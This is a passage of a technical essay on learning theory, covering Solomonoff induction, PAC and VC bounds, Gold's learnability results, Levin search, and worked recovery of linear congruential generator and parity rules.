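The products add up to 65/1024. The alternating predictor started with the least weight and now has nearly all of it. The mixture gives a probability of 99.2% that the next symbol is 0.

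How much did the learner lose by not knowing the right predictor from the start? The usual measure is log loss, in which a predictor that gave the data probability P loses log₂ 1/P bits. The mixture's excess loss over some other predictor is its regret. Every term in the sum for ξ(x) is at least zero, so the sum is no smaller than any one of its terms:

ξ(x) ≥ wᵢ·νᵢ(x)

Taking reciprocals and then logarithms gives

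log₂ 1/ξ(x) − log₂ 1/νᵢ(x) ≤ log₂ 1/wᵢ

This holds for every string, whatever its length or source. In the example, the alternating predictor lost nothing and the mixture lost log₂(1024/65), or 3.98 bits, which is within the bound of log₂ 16, or 4 bits.

With Solomonoff's weights, the regret against a program of ℓ bits is at most ℓ bits. If a program for the running example's generator, including its constants and seed, takes 400 bits, the mixture loses at most 400 bits in total, however long the sequence is. Guessing evenly among 2048 values loses 11 bits per number, so the mixture's total loss is less than the loss from guessing 37 numbers this way. But if the same program takes 40,000 bits in the chosen language, the bound exceeds the 22,528 bits that guessing would lose over the whole cycle.

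### Why no computer can run it

Every computable predictor has unlimited regret against some other computable predictor. Hilary Putnam found this obstacle in 1963, when he was criticising Rudolf Carnap's programme for a formal logic of induction. For any computable predictor, one can write a program that runs the predictor at every step and outputs a bit to which it gave a probability of one half or less. The predictor then loses at least one bit at every step. The program is just the predictor with a few extra lines, so another computable predictor can run it and lose nothing. Solomonoff's mixture has limited regret against every computable predictor, so it cannot be computable.

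A computer can approximate the mixture by running all programs in parallel, a little at a time, and adding 2^−ℓ to its estimate of ξ(x) whenever a program of length ℓ has produced output that begins with x. The estimate only rises, and it approaches the true value. But no general method can tell whether a program that has printed nothing so far will ever print anything (the halting problem), so there is no general way to know how far the estimate is below the true value. A prediction is a ratio of two such estimates, so it can rise or fall as both estimates rise.

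Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, considers what using such an approximation would involve. Anyone who needs a prediction has to stop the calculation at some point. If a computable procedure determines when to stop, the whole method is computable and Putnam's construction defeats it; otherwise, nobody could follow the method.

### Does anything justify preferring short programs?

Even with unlimited computing time, the learner has to choose a language for measuring program length. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025) gives Solomonoff's definition of a universal machine U: for every machine V there is a fixed string v such that U, given v followed by any program for V, does what V would do with that program. The string v works as an interpreter, and switching from V to U can increase a string's Kolmogorov complexity by at most the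 length of v. Hutter writes in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* that this length is reasonable for reasonable machines.

The word "reasonable" matters there because it is easy to build an unreasonable machine. Suppose the program "0" prints the nine numbers of the running sequence followed by 7, and any program that starts with "1" runs the rest of itself on an ordinary universal machine. The new machine is still universal, and every ordinary program is only one bit longer. But half the total weight goes to a program that continues the sequence with 7, so after nine numbers, a learner with this language will be almost certain that 7 comes next. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a general result of this kind from *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015). For sequences of any fixed length, a suitable choice of machine can give the mixture any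 probability distribution over them.

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, accept that for any continuation of a short sequence, one can choose a machine that predicts it. They reply that the predictions stop depending on the machine as the data grow, and suggest prefixing the new data with everything one already knows. The rigged machine does recover, because the program "0" no longer fits the data once 550 appears. Sterkenburg objects that for any two Solomonoff predictors there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

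Neth's *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that two defenses of the predictor conflict. Defenders answer the objection that the choice of language is arbitrary by saying that different versions converge, and they answer the objection that the predictor is uncomputable by offering computable approximations. But the approximations need not converge, so a defender cannot give both answers at once. Requiring the chosen machine to have a short interpreter on some reference machine does not help, because, as Leike's thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) observes, somebody then has to choose the reference machine.

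Sterkenburg also doubts that the theory depends on favoring short programs. The regret bound requires only that every candidate have positive weight. Any predictor corresponds to a code that gives short descriptions to the strings the predictor makes probable, so any predictor favors strings that are simple in some language. However, infinitely many positive weights can add up to at most 1 only if all but finitely many are tiny, so every such mixture must give very long programs little weight. This does not determine how the mixture ranks the programs short enough to matter in practice.

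### Length relative to what the learner already has

Ebtekar and colleagues concede that "simplicity" can stand for almost any preference. They replace it with accessibility, which depends on what a learner already has. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone with an internet connection can fetch it with a short command. So they give the universal machine a library q of all the information available to the learner, and measure the length of programs that may consult it. The resulting mixture is denoted M^q. An interpreter for any language in the library then adds only a pointer's length to a program.

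Their main theorem compares M^q with any rival predictor μₚ, where p is the rival's code, including any data stored in it:

L(M^q, x) − L(μₚ, x) ≤ MI^q(p : x) + constant

L is the total log loss on the data x. MI^q(p : x) is the information that p holds about x beyond what q already provides, defined as

MI^q(p : x) = log₂ [M^(p,q)(x) / M^q(x)]

where M^(p,q) is the mixture with access to both p and q. In words, a rival can beat M^q only to the extent that its code contains information about the data that the learner lacks. The proof is short. A mixture with access to p can run p, so M^(p,q)(x) is at least μₚ(x) divided by a fixed constant. Putting M^(p,q) in place of μₚ in the difference between the losses gives the bound.

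Suppose the library contains the LCG formula and the modulus 2048, and the data are the full cycle of the running generator. A rival that stores all 22,528 bits of the cycle beats M^q by at most about 33 bits plus a constant, because the learner lacks only those 33 bits of settings. If the numbers had come from dice, a stored copy would give an advantage of about 22,528 bits, but nobody could have written that copy in advance. A second theorem shows that a program of length r, using only the library and random bits, produces rivals whose average information about the data is at most r bits plus a constant.

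This is a better reason for the bias than a claim that the world is simple. Ebtekar and colleagues claim only that nothing the learner could realistically have used instead would predict much better than M^q, not that M^q will predict well. That is a reason to choose this bias over another, at least when the constant is small compared with the data.

It does not remove the choice of language, though. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that a finite library can be built into the machine itself, which turns M^q into Solomonoff's original mixture in a different language. But they give a reason to use one language over another, which is that it reflects what the learner has. They would presumably reject the rigged machine because nobody's library has "the nine numbers, then 7" one bit away. But this depends on the library's arrangement as well as its contents. They note that a Library of Babel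 with *Hamlet* on an altar would favour *Hamlet*. They still need a common underlying machine, and suggest that people agree on one that keeps the constants small. For data as short as the nine numbers, a constant of a few hundred bits would make the theorem useless.

Past experience can go either at the start of the sequence being predicted or in the library. Suppose a learner has seen a million zeros. If they are at the start of the sequence, it will predict another zero with near certainty. If they are in the library and a new sequence is about to begin, the probability of a 1 stays above a fixed minimum however many zeros the library holds. Putting prior knowledge in front of the data, as Rathmanner and Hutter advise, is therefore not equivalent to putting the same knowledge in q. Ebtekar and colleagues say that the better arrangement depends on whether the goal is a low total loss over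 all problems or a separate guarantee for each.

The guarantee also depends on log loss, which lets a learner hedge. If the learner must name the next bit and only its mistakes count, a sequence built by Putnam's method makes it wrong every time. On the same sequence, either "always 0" or "always 1" is right at least half the time, though both rules contain almost no information. Ebtekar and colleagues reply that no computable process would produce this sequence, and they leave a bound for other losses to future work.

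The objection about computability also applies to M^q, which is no more computable than Solomonoff's original predictor. Ebtekar and colleagues present M^q as an ideal for a learner with unlimited computing time. Sterkenburg doubts that such an ideal can guide anyone, because for any computable method, one can design a universal machine on which that method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's predictor. The advice to approximate that predictor therefore doesn't rule out any computable method. Sterkenburg recommends asking what bias a method has and which problems it suits.

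A learner can still use the regret bound without settling the dispute. Someone who suspects an LCG can put half the weight on a predictor that searches only LCGs and half on one that searches a much wider space. By the bound, the combined predictor's loss is at most one bit more than that of searching the LCGs alone, and if no LCG fits, it can still use the results of the wider search. However, the wider search may take far more computing time.

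## Working out how many examples are enough

Searching a wider space takes more computing time and more examples, though the number of extra examples is often surprisingly small. In *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) derive how many examples are enough in the simplest case, where the class of rules is finite and contains the true one.

### The bound for a finite class

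Suppose the learner draws its examples independently from a fixed source and every label is correct. A rule's error is the probability that it mislabels a new example from the same source. An error of up to ε is acceptable, so the learner fails if it chooses a rule with a larger error that happens to fit every example seen.

Such a rule labels one random example correctly with probability at most 1 − ε. The draws are independent, so it survives n of them with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. The class has |H| rules, and the probability that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities. Some bad rule therefore survives with probability at most

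|H|·(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ |H|·e^(−εn)

because 1 − ε is never more than e^(−ε). To keep this below a chosen limit δ, it is enough that

n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With that many examples, every consistent rule in the class has an error of at most ε, except with probability δ, so the learner can return the first one it finds. Leslie Valiant introduced this standard of success, called "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, in 1984. "Probably" allows for an unrepresentative sample, and "approximately" for rare cases that a finite sample misses.

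The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of rules in the class. At 1% error, doubling the number of rules requires 69 more examples. How regular the data look makes no difference, because no step of the derivation depends on what the labels look like.

The same argument covers programs. With an alphabet of |Σ| symbols there are |Σ|^L strings of length L, so ln|H| is at most L·ln|Σ|. A learner that doesn't know L can try all programs of length 1, then length 2, and so on, and return the first that fits. It has to divide the allowance δ among the lengths, and a share of 6δ/(π²ℓ²) for length ℓ makes the shares add up to δ. Singhal and colleagues prove in this way that if some program of length L computes the true rule, the returned program's error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

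(L·ln|Σ| + ln(2L²/δ)) / n

In the 16-symbol language described earlier, the formula for the generator used as the running example has 15 symbols. If the examples are random pairs of a number and its successor, the bound requires about 5,230 of them for 1% error at 99% confidence. The generator has only 2048 such pairs, so a full list of them would be shorter than the required sample. The bound is a worst-case guarantee, so it can be far higher than the number of examples actually needed.

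Singhal and colleagues' figures also show the gap. A search guided by a language model found the exact rule for a 10-parity on 100 bits from 100 examples. For a short Python program that computes this parity, with δ set to one in ten billion, the bound guarantees nothing with 200 examples. With 1,000 it guarantees an accuracy of 46.7%, which is worse than coin tossing, and with 10,000 it guarantees 94.7%. Counting the program's length in Python tokens instead of characters raises the last two figures to 76.5% and 97.6%.

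### Ten hidden positions among a hundred

For 10-parity, counting the candidates directly does much better than counting programs. Naming one of the 17 trillion candidates (1.73 × 10¹³) takes 44 bits. The natural logarithm of their number is 30.5, and the finite-class bound for 1% error at 99% confidence is

(30.5 + 4.6) / 0.01 ≈ 3,500 examples

Even this is far too many, because the bound allows for wrong rules that err only slightly more than 1% of the time, while any two different parities disagree on half of all strings. They disagree exactly when the string has an odd number of ones in the positions that belong to one rule but not the other. Each random example therefore eliminates a given wrong candidate with probability one half, so the candidate survives n examples with probability 2⁻ⁿ.

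| Random examples | Wrong candidates left, on average |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 × 10¹³ |
| 44 | about 1 |
| 51 | 0.008 |
| 64 | 0.0000009 |

So 51 examples identify the rule exactly with more than 99% confidence, and with 64 the risk of error is about one in a million. No method can succeed with many fewer examples, because each label carries at most one bit. With 43 examples, the labels can form only about half as many patterns as there are candidate rules, so any learner would fail to identify at least 49% of those rules.

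Majority rules are easier to see in the data than parities. In a majority rule, the label is one when at least two of three hidden positions hold a one. Each hidden position agrees with the label three quarters of the time, which a simple count will reveal. There are 161,700 such rules on 100 bits, as many as there are 3-parities, so the finite-class bound is the same for both, about 1,660 examples. But two majority rules that share two positions disagree on only a quarter of all strings, so wrong candidates take more examples to rule out. Bringing the expected number of wrong rules below 0.01 takes 36 random examples for majority and 24 for parity, even though parity looks random.

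XGBoost's 200 examples were therefore more than enough to single out the right rule, so a shortage of data doesn't explain its failure on 3-parity and 10-parity. The counting argument shows that the examples rule out every candidate except the right one, but not how a learner can find that one in a reasonable time.

### When a fit is evidence

For the number sequence, a learner who knows that the generator has modulus 2048 and full period has even fewer candidates. The Hull–Dobell conditions require an odd increment, which leaves 1024 choices, and a multiplier one more than a multiple of 4, which leaves 512. With 2048 possible seeds, there are

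2¹⁰ × 2⁹ × 2¹¹ = 2³⁰

combinations. Each number in the sequence supplies 11 bits, so two numbers cannot identify the combination and three might.

Three numbers are enough to identify a generator of this kind. The first is the seed. Subtracting neighbouring numbers then leaves exactly one possible multiplier and one increment, because the first difference is always odd.

Suppose the numbers came from dice. The 2³⁰ candidates can produce at most 2³⁰ different sequences of any one length, while each additional number multiplies the count of possible sequences by 2048.

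| Numbers seen | Possible sequences | Chance that random numbers fit some candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2³³ | 1 in 8 |
| 4 | 2⁴⁴ | 1 in 16,384 |
| 5 | 2⁵⁵ | 1 in 34 million |
| 9 | 2⁹⁹ | 1 in 590 quintillion |

A fit to three numbers is weak evidence that the source is such a generator, but a fit to five is very strong evidence. The strength depends on the surplus, which is the number of bits in the data minus the number needed to name a candidate. Five numbers leave a surplus of 25 bits, so random numbers would produce a fit with probability at most 2⁻²⁵. Sixty-four parity labels leave a surplus of 20 bits. The rule based on Champernowne's number never has a surplus, so its perfect fit is not evidence for it.

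The figure of 1 in 34 million is the chance of a fit if the numbers are random, not the chance that the numbers are random given a fit. Someone who initially put the odds at a million to one against an LCG should put them at about 34 to 1 in favour after a fit to five numbers.

The count must also include every candidate the learner was prepared to accept. If she had tried a thousand families of generators, each with 2³⁰ members, and reported only the one that worked, the chance of fitting five random numbers would rise to about 1 in 34,000. The problem is worse if she designs the family after looking at the data, as with the rigged cubics. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David make the same point about description length. The bound holds even for a language rigged to favour one rule, provided its inventor chose it before seeing the examples.

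### Short rules, or few rules?

Finding the shortest consistent program is often infeasible, but Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth showed in *Occam's razor* (1987) that a fast method of finding a nearly shortest consistent rule is enough for PAC learning in polynomial time. Leaving aside the length of the inputs, such a method, later called an Occam algorithm, takes n examples labelled by a rule of s bits and returns a consistent rule of at most s^α·n^β bits, where α and β are fixed and β is less than 1.

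The condition on β means that the rule's length must grow more slowly than the number of examples. A rule that lists the examples grows in proportion to them, so it doesn't qualify. Any real compression is enough eventually, but poor compression requires many more examples. A learner that describes a 10-parity in 44 bits needs about 3,500 examples by the finite-class bound. If its rules could instead grow to 44·√n bits for n examples, the same calculation would give 9.3 million.

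In 1990, Board and Pitt proved a partial converse for classes that are closed under exception lists, meaning that one can attach a finite list of corrections to any rule in the class and still have a rule in the class. If such a class is PAC learnable, it has an Occam algorithm. The length of the rules in their construction depended on the confidence the user demanded. *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail, 2023) removes this limitation.

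Shalizi argues in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) that these theorems do not prove that simple explanations are more likely to be right, and he has a good counterexample. He numbers all possible rules in some order and admits only those whose number has the form m^(m^m), where m is a prime no larger than the number of examples. With 1,000 examples there are 168 such rules, almost all of them extremely long. The fourth has a serial number of almost 700,000 digits, and the later numbers are far longer. Yet the chance that any of these rules with an error rate above 1% fits all 1,000 examples is at most 168 × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

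So the bound is tighter when there are fewer candidates, and short rules benefit because there are few of them. Shalizi adds that Occam's razor is supposed to lead to the truth, whereas these theorems concern prediction, and a model known to be false sometimes predicts better than the true one when data are scarce. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) likewise observe in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* that passages in the founding papers could easily lead a reader to think the theorems justify the razor itself. Shalizi's argument seems right, and it fits the preceding section's conclusion that a preference for short programs needs some other defence.

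### Infinite classes and the sine wave

If a class has infinitely many rules, ln|H| is infinite and the bound is useless. Some infinite classes are still easy to learn, such as threshold rules, which label a number 1 if it lies below some cut-off and 0 otherwise. There are infinitely many possible cut-offs, but on any ten distinct numbers they produce only eleven different labellings.

The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, makes this precise. A class shatters a set of inputs if its rules can produce every possible labelling of those inputs with zeros and ones. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set it shatters. For thresholds it is 1, because no threshold can label the smaller of two numbers 0 and the larger 1. For intervals on a line it is 2, and for rectangles with horizontal and vertical sides it is 4. Shattering d inputs takes at least 2ᵈ rules,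 so the VC dimension of a finite class H is at most log₂|H|.

On n inputs, with n larger than d + 1, a class of VC dimension d produces at most (en/d)ᵈ labellings, where e is 2.718…. For a fixed d this grows like a power of n, while the probability that a bad rule survives shrinks exponentially, so enough examples always eliminate the bad rules. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give the number needed for PAC learning as at least a constant times

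(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε

and at most another constant times the same expression with d·ln(1/ε) in place of d. The VC dimension has thus taken over the role of ln|H|.

If a class of rules has infinite VC dimension, no number of examples is enough. For any n, the class shatters some set of 2n inputs. Seeing n examples from this set reveals nothing about the labels of the other inputs, since every labelling of them is still consistent with some rule in the class. For some rule in the class, the learner will have an error of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

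One might expect a formula with a single adjustable setting to be safe from this. The standard counterexample labels a number x as 1 if sin(θx) is positive and 0 otherwise, with θ as the only setting. Take the inputs 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, for as many places as desired. To produce the labels y₁, y₂, y₃, …, set

θ = π·(1 + Σ (1 − yᵢ)·10ⁱ)

For the labels 1, 0, 1 this gives θ = 101π. The three values of θx are 10.1π, 1.01π and 0.101π, and their sines are positive, negative and positive, which matches the labels. In general, multiplying by the j-th input turns the terms beyond the j-th into multiples of 2π, which do not affect the sine. The j-th term adds π exactly when the label is 0, which makes the sine negative. The earlier terms are too small to change the sign.

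A suitable θ therefore exists for any labels, and the VC dimension is infinite. θ stores the labels in its digits, as the position in Champernowne's number does. If θ were limited to 64 bits, the class would have at most 2⁶⁴ rules, and the finite-class bound would require about 4,900 examples for 1% error and 99% confidence. The number of settings in a formula is a poor measure of its flexibility, because one setting can hold any amount of information.

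The class of all programs also has infinite VC dimension, since for any finite list of labels, some program produces it. The program-length bound avoids this problem by letting the number of examples depend on the length of the true program. A learner cannot determine in advance how many examples it will need, but once it has found a program that fits, it can compute an error guarantee from that program's length.

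### Being right without knowing it

In 1967, E. Mark Gold studied a model that offers no such guarantee at any point. He defined a language as any set of strings. The learner receives an endless sequence of strings from an unknown language. The strings can come in any order and can repeat, but every string in the language must appear at least once. After each string, the learner names a language, and it succeeds if, from some point on, it always names the right one. Gold called this identification in the limit. A class of languages is learnable if a single learner succeeds on every language in the class, in whatever order the strings arrive.

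The class of all finite sets of numbers is learnable by a method that always guesses exactly the numbers seen so far. Every member of the set eventually appears, and the guess is correct from then on. But the learner can never confirm that its guess is correct. Even if it has seen only 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, each many times, the next number may still be 6.

Adding a single infinite set to this class makes it unlearnable. Let L₁ contain only 1, L₂ contain 1 and 2, and so on, and let L∞ contain all the whole numbers from 1 upwards. Suppose some learner could learn all of these. An opponent shows it the number 1 repeatedly until it guesses L₁, then 1 and 2 until it guesses L₂, then 1, 2 and 3 until it guesses L₃, and so on for ever. The learner must eventually make each of these guesses, or it would fail on that finite set. Every whole number from 1 upwards appears in the resulting sequence, so it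 is a proper presentation of L∞. But the learner keeps returning to finite guesses, so it never settles on L∞.

The same proof rules out any class that contains an infinite chain of growing languages together with their union. Positive examples never contradict a guess that is too large, because every string the learner receives belongs to the true language and therefore also to the guess. Negative examples remove the difficulty in this case. A learner that is also told which numbers are not in the set can guess L∞ until the first exclusion, and then guess the finite set that runs up to the largest number it knows to be included.

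Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, corrects several misreadings of the theorem, including the claim that it shows the grammar of a natural language is too complex to learn from examples. Learnability is a property of classes of languages, since any single language is trivially learnable by a learner that always guesses it. Whether a class is learnable depends on how its languages overlap, not on how complex each one is, much as the distance between two parities determined how quickly examples could separate them. An infinite class of arbitrarily complex languages is easy to learn if no two share a sentence, because the first sentence identifies the language. The theorem also applies to every learner, including those with strong biases or limited memory.

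Number sequences are easier to learn than languages because a wrong rule eventually predicts a wrong number. Suppose a learner has a list of rules, can compute any term from each, and always guesses the first rule that fits the data. Only finitely many rules come before the true one, and each either generates the same sequence, and so is also correct, or is eventually ruled out. The learner therefore ends with a correct rule. If the list also contains rules such as "the running sequence for a million numbers, then zeros", the learner may be right from the third number onwards without ever being able to exclude the alternatives. If the list contains only the 2³⁰ full-period generators, the learner can know it is right after three numbers, because no alternatives are left.

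### Where the assumptions fail

The PAC bounds assume independent draws from the same source that supplies the test cases. Suppose positions 7 and 8 are equal in every training string. A parity that uses position 7 but not 8 then agrees with the parity that uses 8 instead, so no number of such strings will separate them. The guarantee still holds for further strings from the same source, but it doesn't cover strings in which the two positions differ, and such shifts are common in practice. Near-duplicates also weaken the bound, since a copy eliminates no further candidates.

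The true rule may also lie outside the class. If the labels come from a parity over eleven positions, every 10-parity is wrong on half of all strings, however many examples the learner sees. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David divide the error of a learner that picks the best-fitting rule into two parts. Approximation error is the error of the best rule in the class, and estimation error is the additional error from choosing a rule based on a finite sample. More examples reduce only the estimation error. A larger class can reduce the approximation error but tends to raise the estimation error. Without the assumption that the class contains the true rule, a learner can aim only for an error within ε of the best rule's error, and the general bound grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. For the 1.73 × 10¹³ parities, with ε = 1% and 99% confidence, the bound rises from 3,500 examples to about 716,000.

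Noise does the most damage to a learner that accepts only a perfect fit. Sakakibara, in *Occam Algorithms for Learning from Noisy Examples*, points out that the original Occam results depend strongly on perfect data. If each label is wrong with probability 10%, the true parity fits 64 examples with probability 0.9⁶⁴, or about one in 850, so the learner would almost certainly reject it. The learner should instead choose the candidate with the fewest errors. By a calculation like the earlier one, 158 examples are then enough for 99% confidence. Noise at this level only triples the number of examples needed, but it makes the right candidate far harder to find.

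## Searching the space for a rule that fits

Enough examples will rule out every wrong candidate, but the learner still has to find the right one. The simplest method is to try the candidates one at a time, shortest first, and stop at the first that fits.

### Trying every program in order of length

Singhal and colleagues work out the cost for programs written in the 128 ASCII characters. There are 128¹⁰ strings of ten characters, or about 1.2 × 10²¹. A computer that tested a billion of them per second would need about 37,000 years, and ten characters is not much. In Python, the rule of the running generator takes 17:

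(293*x+1033)%2048

Each additional character multiplies the number of candidates by 128 but raises the finite-class bound by only 485 examples at 1% error.

A smaller alphabet makes the search much shorter. In the 16-symbol language described earlier, the same rule is 15 symbols long, so there are about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ candidates, which would take 37 years to test at the same speed.

Some programs also never stop, so Singhal and colleagues give each one a fixed amount of time and reject any that run over. If the limit is too low, the learner rejects the right program, and if it is too high, the learner spends most of its time running endless loops.

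### Levin's universal search

In 1973 Leonid Levin published a method that needs no such limit. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Hutter, 2007) introduces it with two algorithms, A and B, that might solve a problem. Someone who doesn't know which is faster can alternate between them, one step at a time, and stop when either finishes. This takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone.

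Levin's search does this with all programs. There are infinitely many, so they can't have equal shares of the time. A self-delimiting program of ℓ bits gets the fraction 2^−ℓ, the same as its weight in Solomonoff's mixture. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes a version that works in phases. In phase i, every program shorter than i bits runs from the beginning for 2^(i−ℓ) steps, so a 3-bit program gets two steps in phase 4, four in phase 5 and eight in phase 6. Phase i takes at most 2^i steps in total.

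Suppose a program of ℓ bits produces a solution, and the search confirms it, in t steps. This happens at the latest in the first phase that allows the program t steps, and for that phase 2^i is at most 2·2^ℓ·t. All the phases up to then add up to less than twice the last one, so the whole search takes fewer than

4 · 2^ℓ · t

steps. A version that runs the programs side by side, without restarting them, does not need the 4.

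The order in which programs succeed therefore depends on ℓ + log₂ t, where ℓ is a program's length in bits and t is its running time in steps. The search finds a 60-bit program that takes a thousand steps before a 50-bit program that takes a billion, because the sum is about 70 for the first and about 80 for the second.

Universal search works for any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Finding a rule for given data is such a problem, because the learner can run a proposed rule and compare its output with the data. The programs in the search can be candidate rules or methods that read the data and work out a rule. If a fast method exists for a family of problems, universal search is slower than that method by a factor that depends on the method's length and not on the data. There is a fast method for LCGs, so universal search would, in principle, also recover LCGs whose settings have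 thousands of digits.

The factor makes this useless in practice. If the fast method takes 2,000 bits to write down, the factor is 2²⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰². Even for the 60-bit formula of the running generator, the factor is more than a quintillion.

Hutter's paper gives another example of how weak such guarantees are. A cruder search called SIMPLE runs the first program on its list every second step, the second program every second remaining step, and so on, in the order 1213121412131215. SIMPLE is at most a constant factor slower than the search in phases, because that search is itself a program on SIMPLE's list.

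He also constructs an algorithm without the large factor. It spends 10% of its time listing mathematical proofs to find ones showing that a program solves the problem within some time bound, 10% computing those bounds, and 80% running whichever proven program currently has the lowest bound. The total time is at most five times the bound of any program that has such a proof, plus the time for finding the proof and evaluating the bound. But finding a proof of 1,000 bits can take more than 10³⁰⁰ steps, so the large factor has only been replaced by a large added term. The algorithm also needs a formal statement of the problem.

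Levin (2022), in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem or predicting the Higgs boson?*, doubts that the factor must be enormous. Every bit that a programming language wastes doubles the search time, so keeping the factor small would require an extremely concise language. He suspects that human brains have something like it, since they evolved for "jumping in trees" and still prove theorems. He also asks whether some search algorithm is so good that no other can beat it tenfold, even on a selected infinite set of problems, which remains an open question. The argument from human success is weak because, as Levin mentions, mathematicians also draw on centuries of earlier results, which may shorten their search more than any conciseness in the brain's language.

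### Recovering the generator from five numbers

The LCG gives way to algebra. Suppose a learner sees only 1, 1326, 431, 340, 301 and knows neither the multiplier a, the increment c nor the modulus m. As before, subtracting neighbours removes c. The differences are

1325, −895, −91, −39

and each is a times the one before, apart from multiples of m. Call three successive differences y₁, y₂ and y₃. Modulo m, y₂ equals a·y₁ and y₃ equals a²·y₁, so y₁·y₃ and y₂² are both a²·y₁². Subtracting one from the other removes a as well, and leaves a multiple of m. The four differences give two such multiples:

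(−91)(1325) − (−895)² = −921,600

(−39)(−895) − (−91)² = 26,624

Their greatest common divisor must also be a multiple of m. Euclid's algorithm finds it by repeatedly replacing the larger number with its remainder on division by the smaller. Ignoring the sign, the numbers run

921,600, 26,624, 16,384, 10,240, 6,144, 4,096, 2,048, 0

so the divisor is 2048, and the learner takes this as m.

The first two differences now give the multiplier, from 1325·a ≡ −895 (mod 2048). To divide by 1325, the learner needs a number whose product with 1325 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2048. Another run of Euclid's algorithm gives 677. Multiplying −895 by 677 gives a = 293 modulo 2048, and the increment is 1326 − 293·1 = 1033. To predict the next number, the learner computes 301·293 + 1033 = 89,226 and reduces it modulo 2048 to get 1162, which is the sixth number of the sequence.

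If the numbers had come from dice, the calculation would almost always have failed because the common divisor would have been too small to be the modulus. A modulus must be larger than every number in the sequence, and two unrelated whole numbers have a common divisor above 1326 only about once in 2,200 cases.

Sometimes the divisor is a multiple of m instead of m itself. The two products above are −450 × 2048 and 13 × 2048, and their divisor is exactly 2048 because 450 and 13 have no common factor. Two random whole numbers have a common factor about 39% of the time. A sixth number in the sequence adds a third product and reduces the risk to about 17%, and a sequence of 13 numbers reduces it to 0.1%. *DeadSecCTF 2023*, a write-up of a hacking contest, describes a case with six numbers where the divisor was five times the modulus.

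This problem arises in the running sequence if the learner starts one number later, with 1326, 431, 340, 301, 1162. The products are then 13 and −39 times 2048, which makes the divisor 26,624. With this modulus the learner obtains a = 24,869 and c = 11,273, a rule that reproduces the first four numbers but gives 15,498 instead of 1162 for the fifth. Since 26,624 is a multiple of the true modulus m, the prediction is still right modulo m, so the error of 14,336 is also a multiple of m. The learner can therefore correct the modulus by taking the greatest common divisor of 14,336 and 26,624, which is 2048.

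In *How to Predict Congruential Generators* (1990), Krawczyk credits Joan Boyar with proving that a predictor can recover from every wrong modulus by replacing its estimate of m with a proper divisor of that estimate. Each correction at least halves the estimate, so a 40-bit estimate needs fewer than 40 corrections.

Another remedy is to list the divisors. Reeds (1977), in *“Cracking” a Random Number Generator*, imagined an analyst who has intercepted a message enciphered with an unknown LCG and suspects that it contains the word "Pakistan". If the analyst guesses the word's position correctly, they recover four consecutive outputs: 1865, 7648, 825 and 2582. Four outputs give only one multiple of the modulus, 36,392,598. It has 64 divisors, but the modulus must exceed 7648 and, by the rules of the cipher, cannot exceed 10,000. Only 8397 is in that range, and the analyst can use it to decipher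 the next words, "and Israel". Finding all the divisors requires factorising, which becomes very slow for large numbers. Euclid's algorithm needs no factorising, and its number of steps grows only in proportion to the number of digits.

The multiplier a is also ambiguous if the first difference and m have a common factor d, because the division then determines a only modulo m/d. But *Cryptanalysis of Pseudorandom Generators* proves that d also divides all the later differences, so every remaining multiplier produces the same sequence.

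Boyar also proved that a learner can efficiently predict rules such as

xₜ₊₁ = (a·xₜ² + b·xₜ + c) mod m

with unknown settings. Krawczyk widened the class to include polynomials of any fixed degree in several earlier numbers. His predictor never works out the settings. For the rule above, it forms the triple (xₜ², xₜ, 1) from the current number and tries to write it as a sum of multiples of earlier triples. The next number is always the same combination of the triple's entries, so the same multiples of the numbers that followed the earlier triples give the prediction. The predictor starts with ordinary fractions, and its first wrong answer supplies a multiple of m. Before that, it can fail at most once for each term in the formula. The method requires whole outputs. If the generator prints only the high digits, these equations hold only approximately and the learner needs heavier machinery.

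### Solving for a hidden parity

Parity rules can be written as equations as well. Let sᵢ be 1 if position i is one of the hidden positions and 0 otherwise, and write "odd" as 1 and "even" as 0. The string 10110 with the label "even" then gives the equation s₁ + s₃ + s₄ = 0 modulo 2. Adding two such equations modulo 2 gives another true equation, and any unknown that appears in both cancels. Gaussian elimination does this systematically until each equation contains a single unknown.

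Here is the five-bit problem from the beginning, with its three examples (A, B and C) and two more. This time the learner doesn't know how many positions are hidden. Each entry shows the string, then the label.

| Row | Given | Position 1 cleared | Position 2 cleared | Position 3 cleared | Position 4 cleared | Position 5 cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10110, 0 | 10110, 0 | 10110, 0 | 10011, 1 | 10000, 0 | 10000, 0 |
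| B | 01100, 1 | 01100, 1 | 01100, 1 | 01001, 0 | 01001, 0 | 01000, 1 |
| C | 11011, 0 | 01101, 0 | 00001, 1 | 00001, 1 | 00001, 1 | 00001, 1 |
| D | 00101, 1 | 00101, 1 | 00101, 1 | 00101, 1 | 00101, 1 | 00100, 0 |
| E | 11001, 0 | 01111, 0 | 00011, 1 | 00011, 1 | 00011, 1 | 00010, 0 |
| Step | | add A to C, E | add B to C, E | add D to A, B | add E to A | add C to B, D, E |

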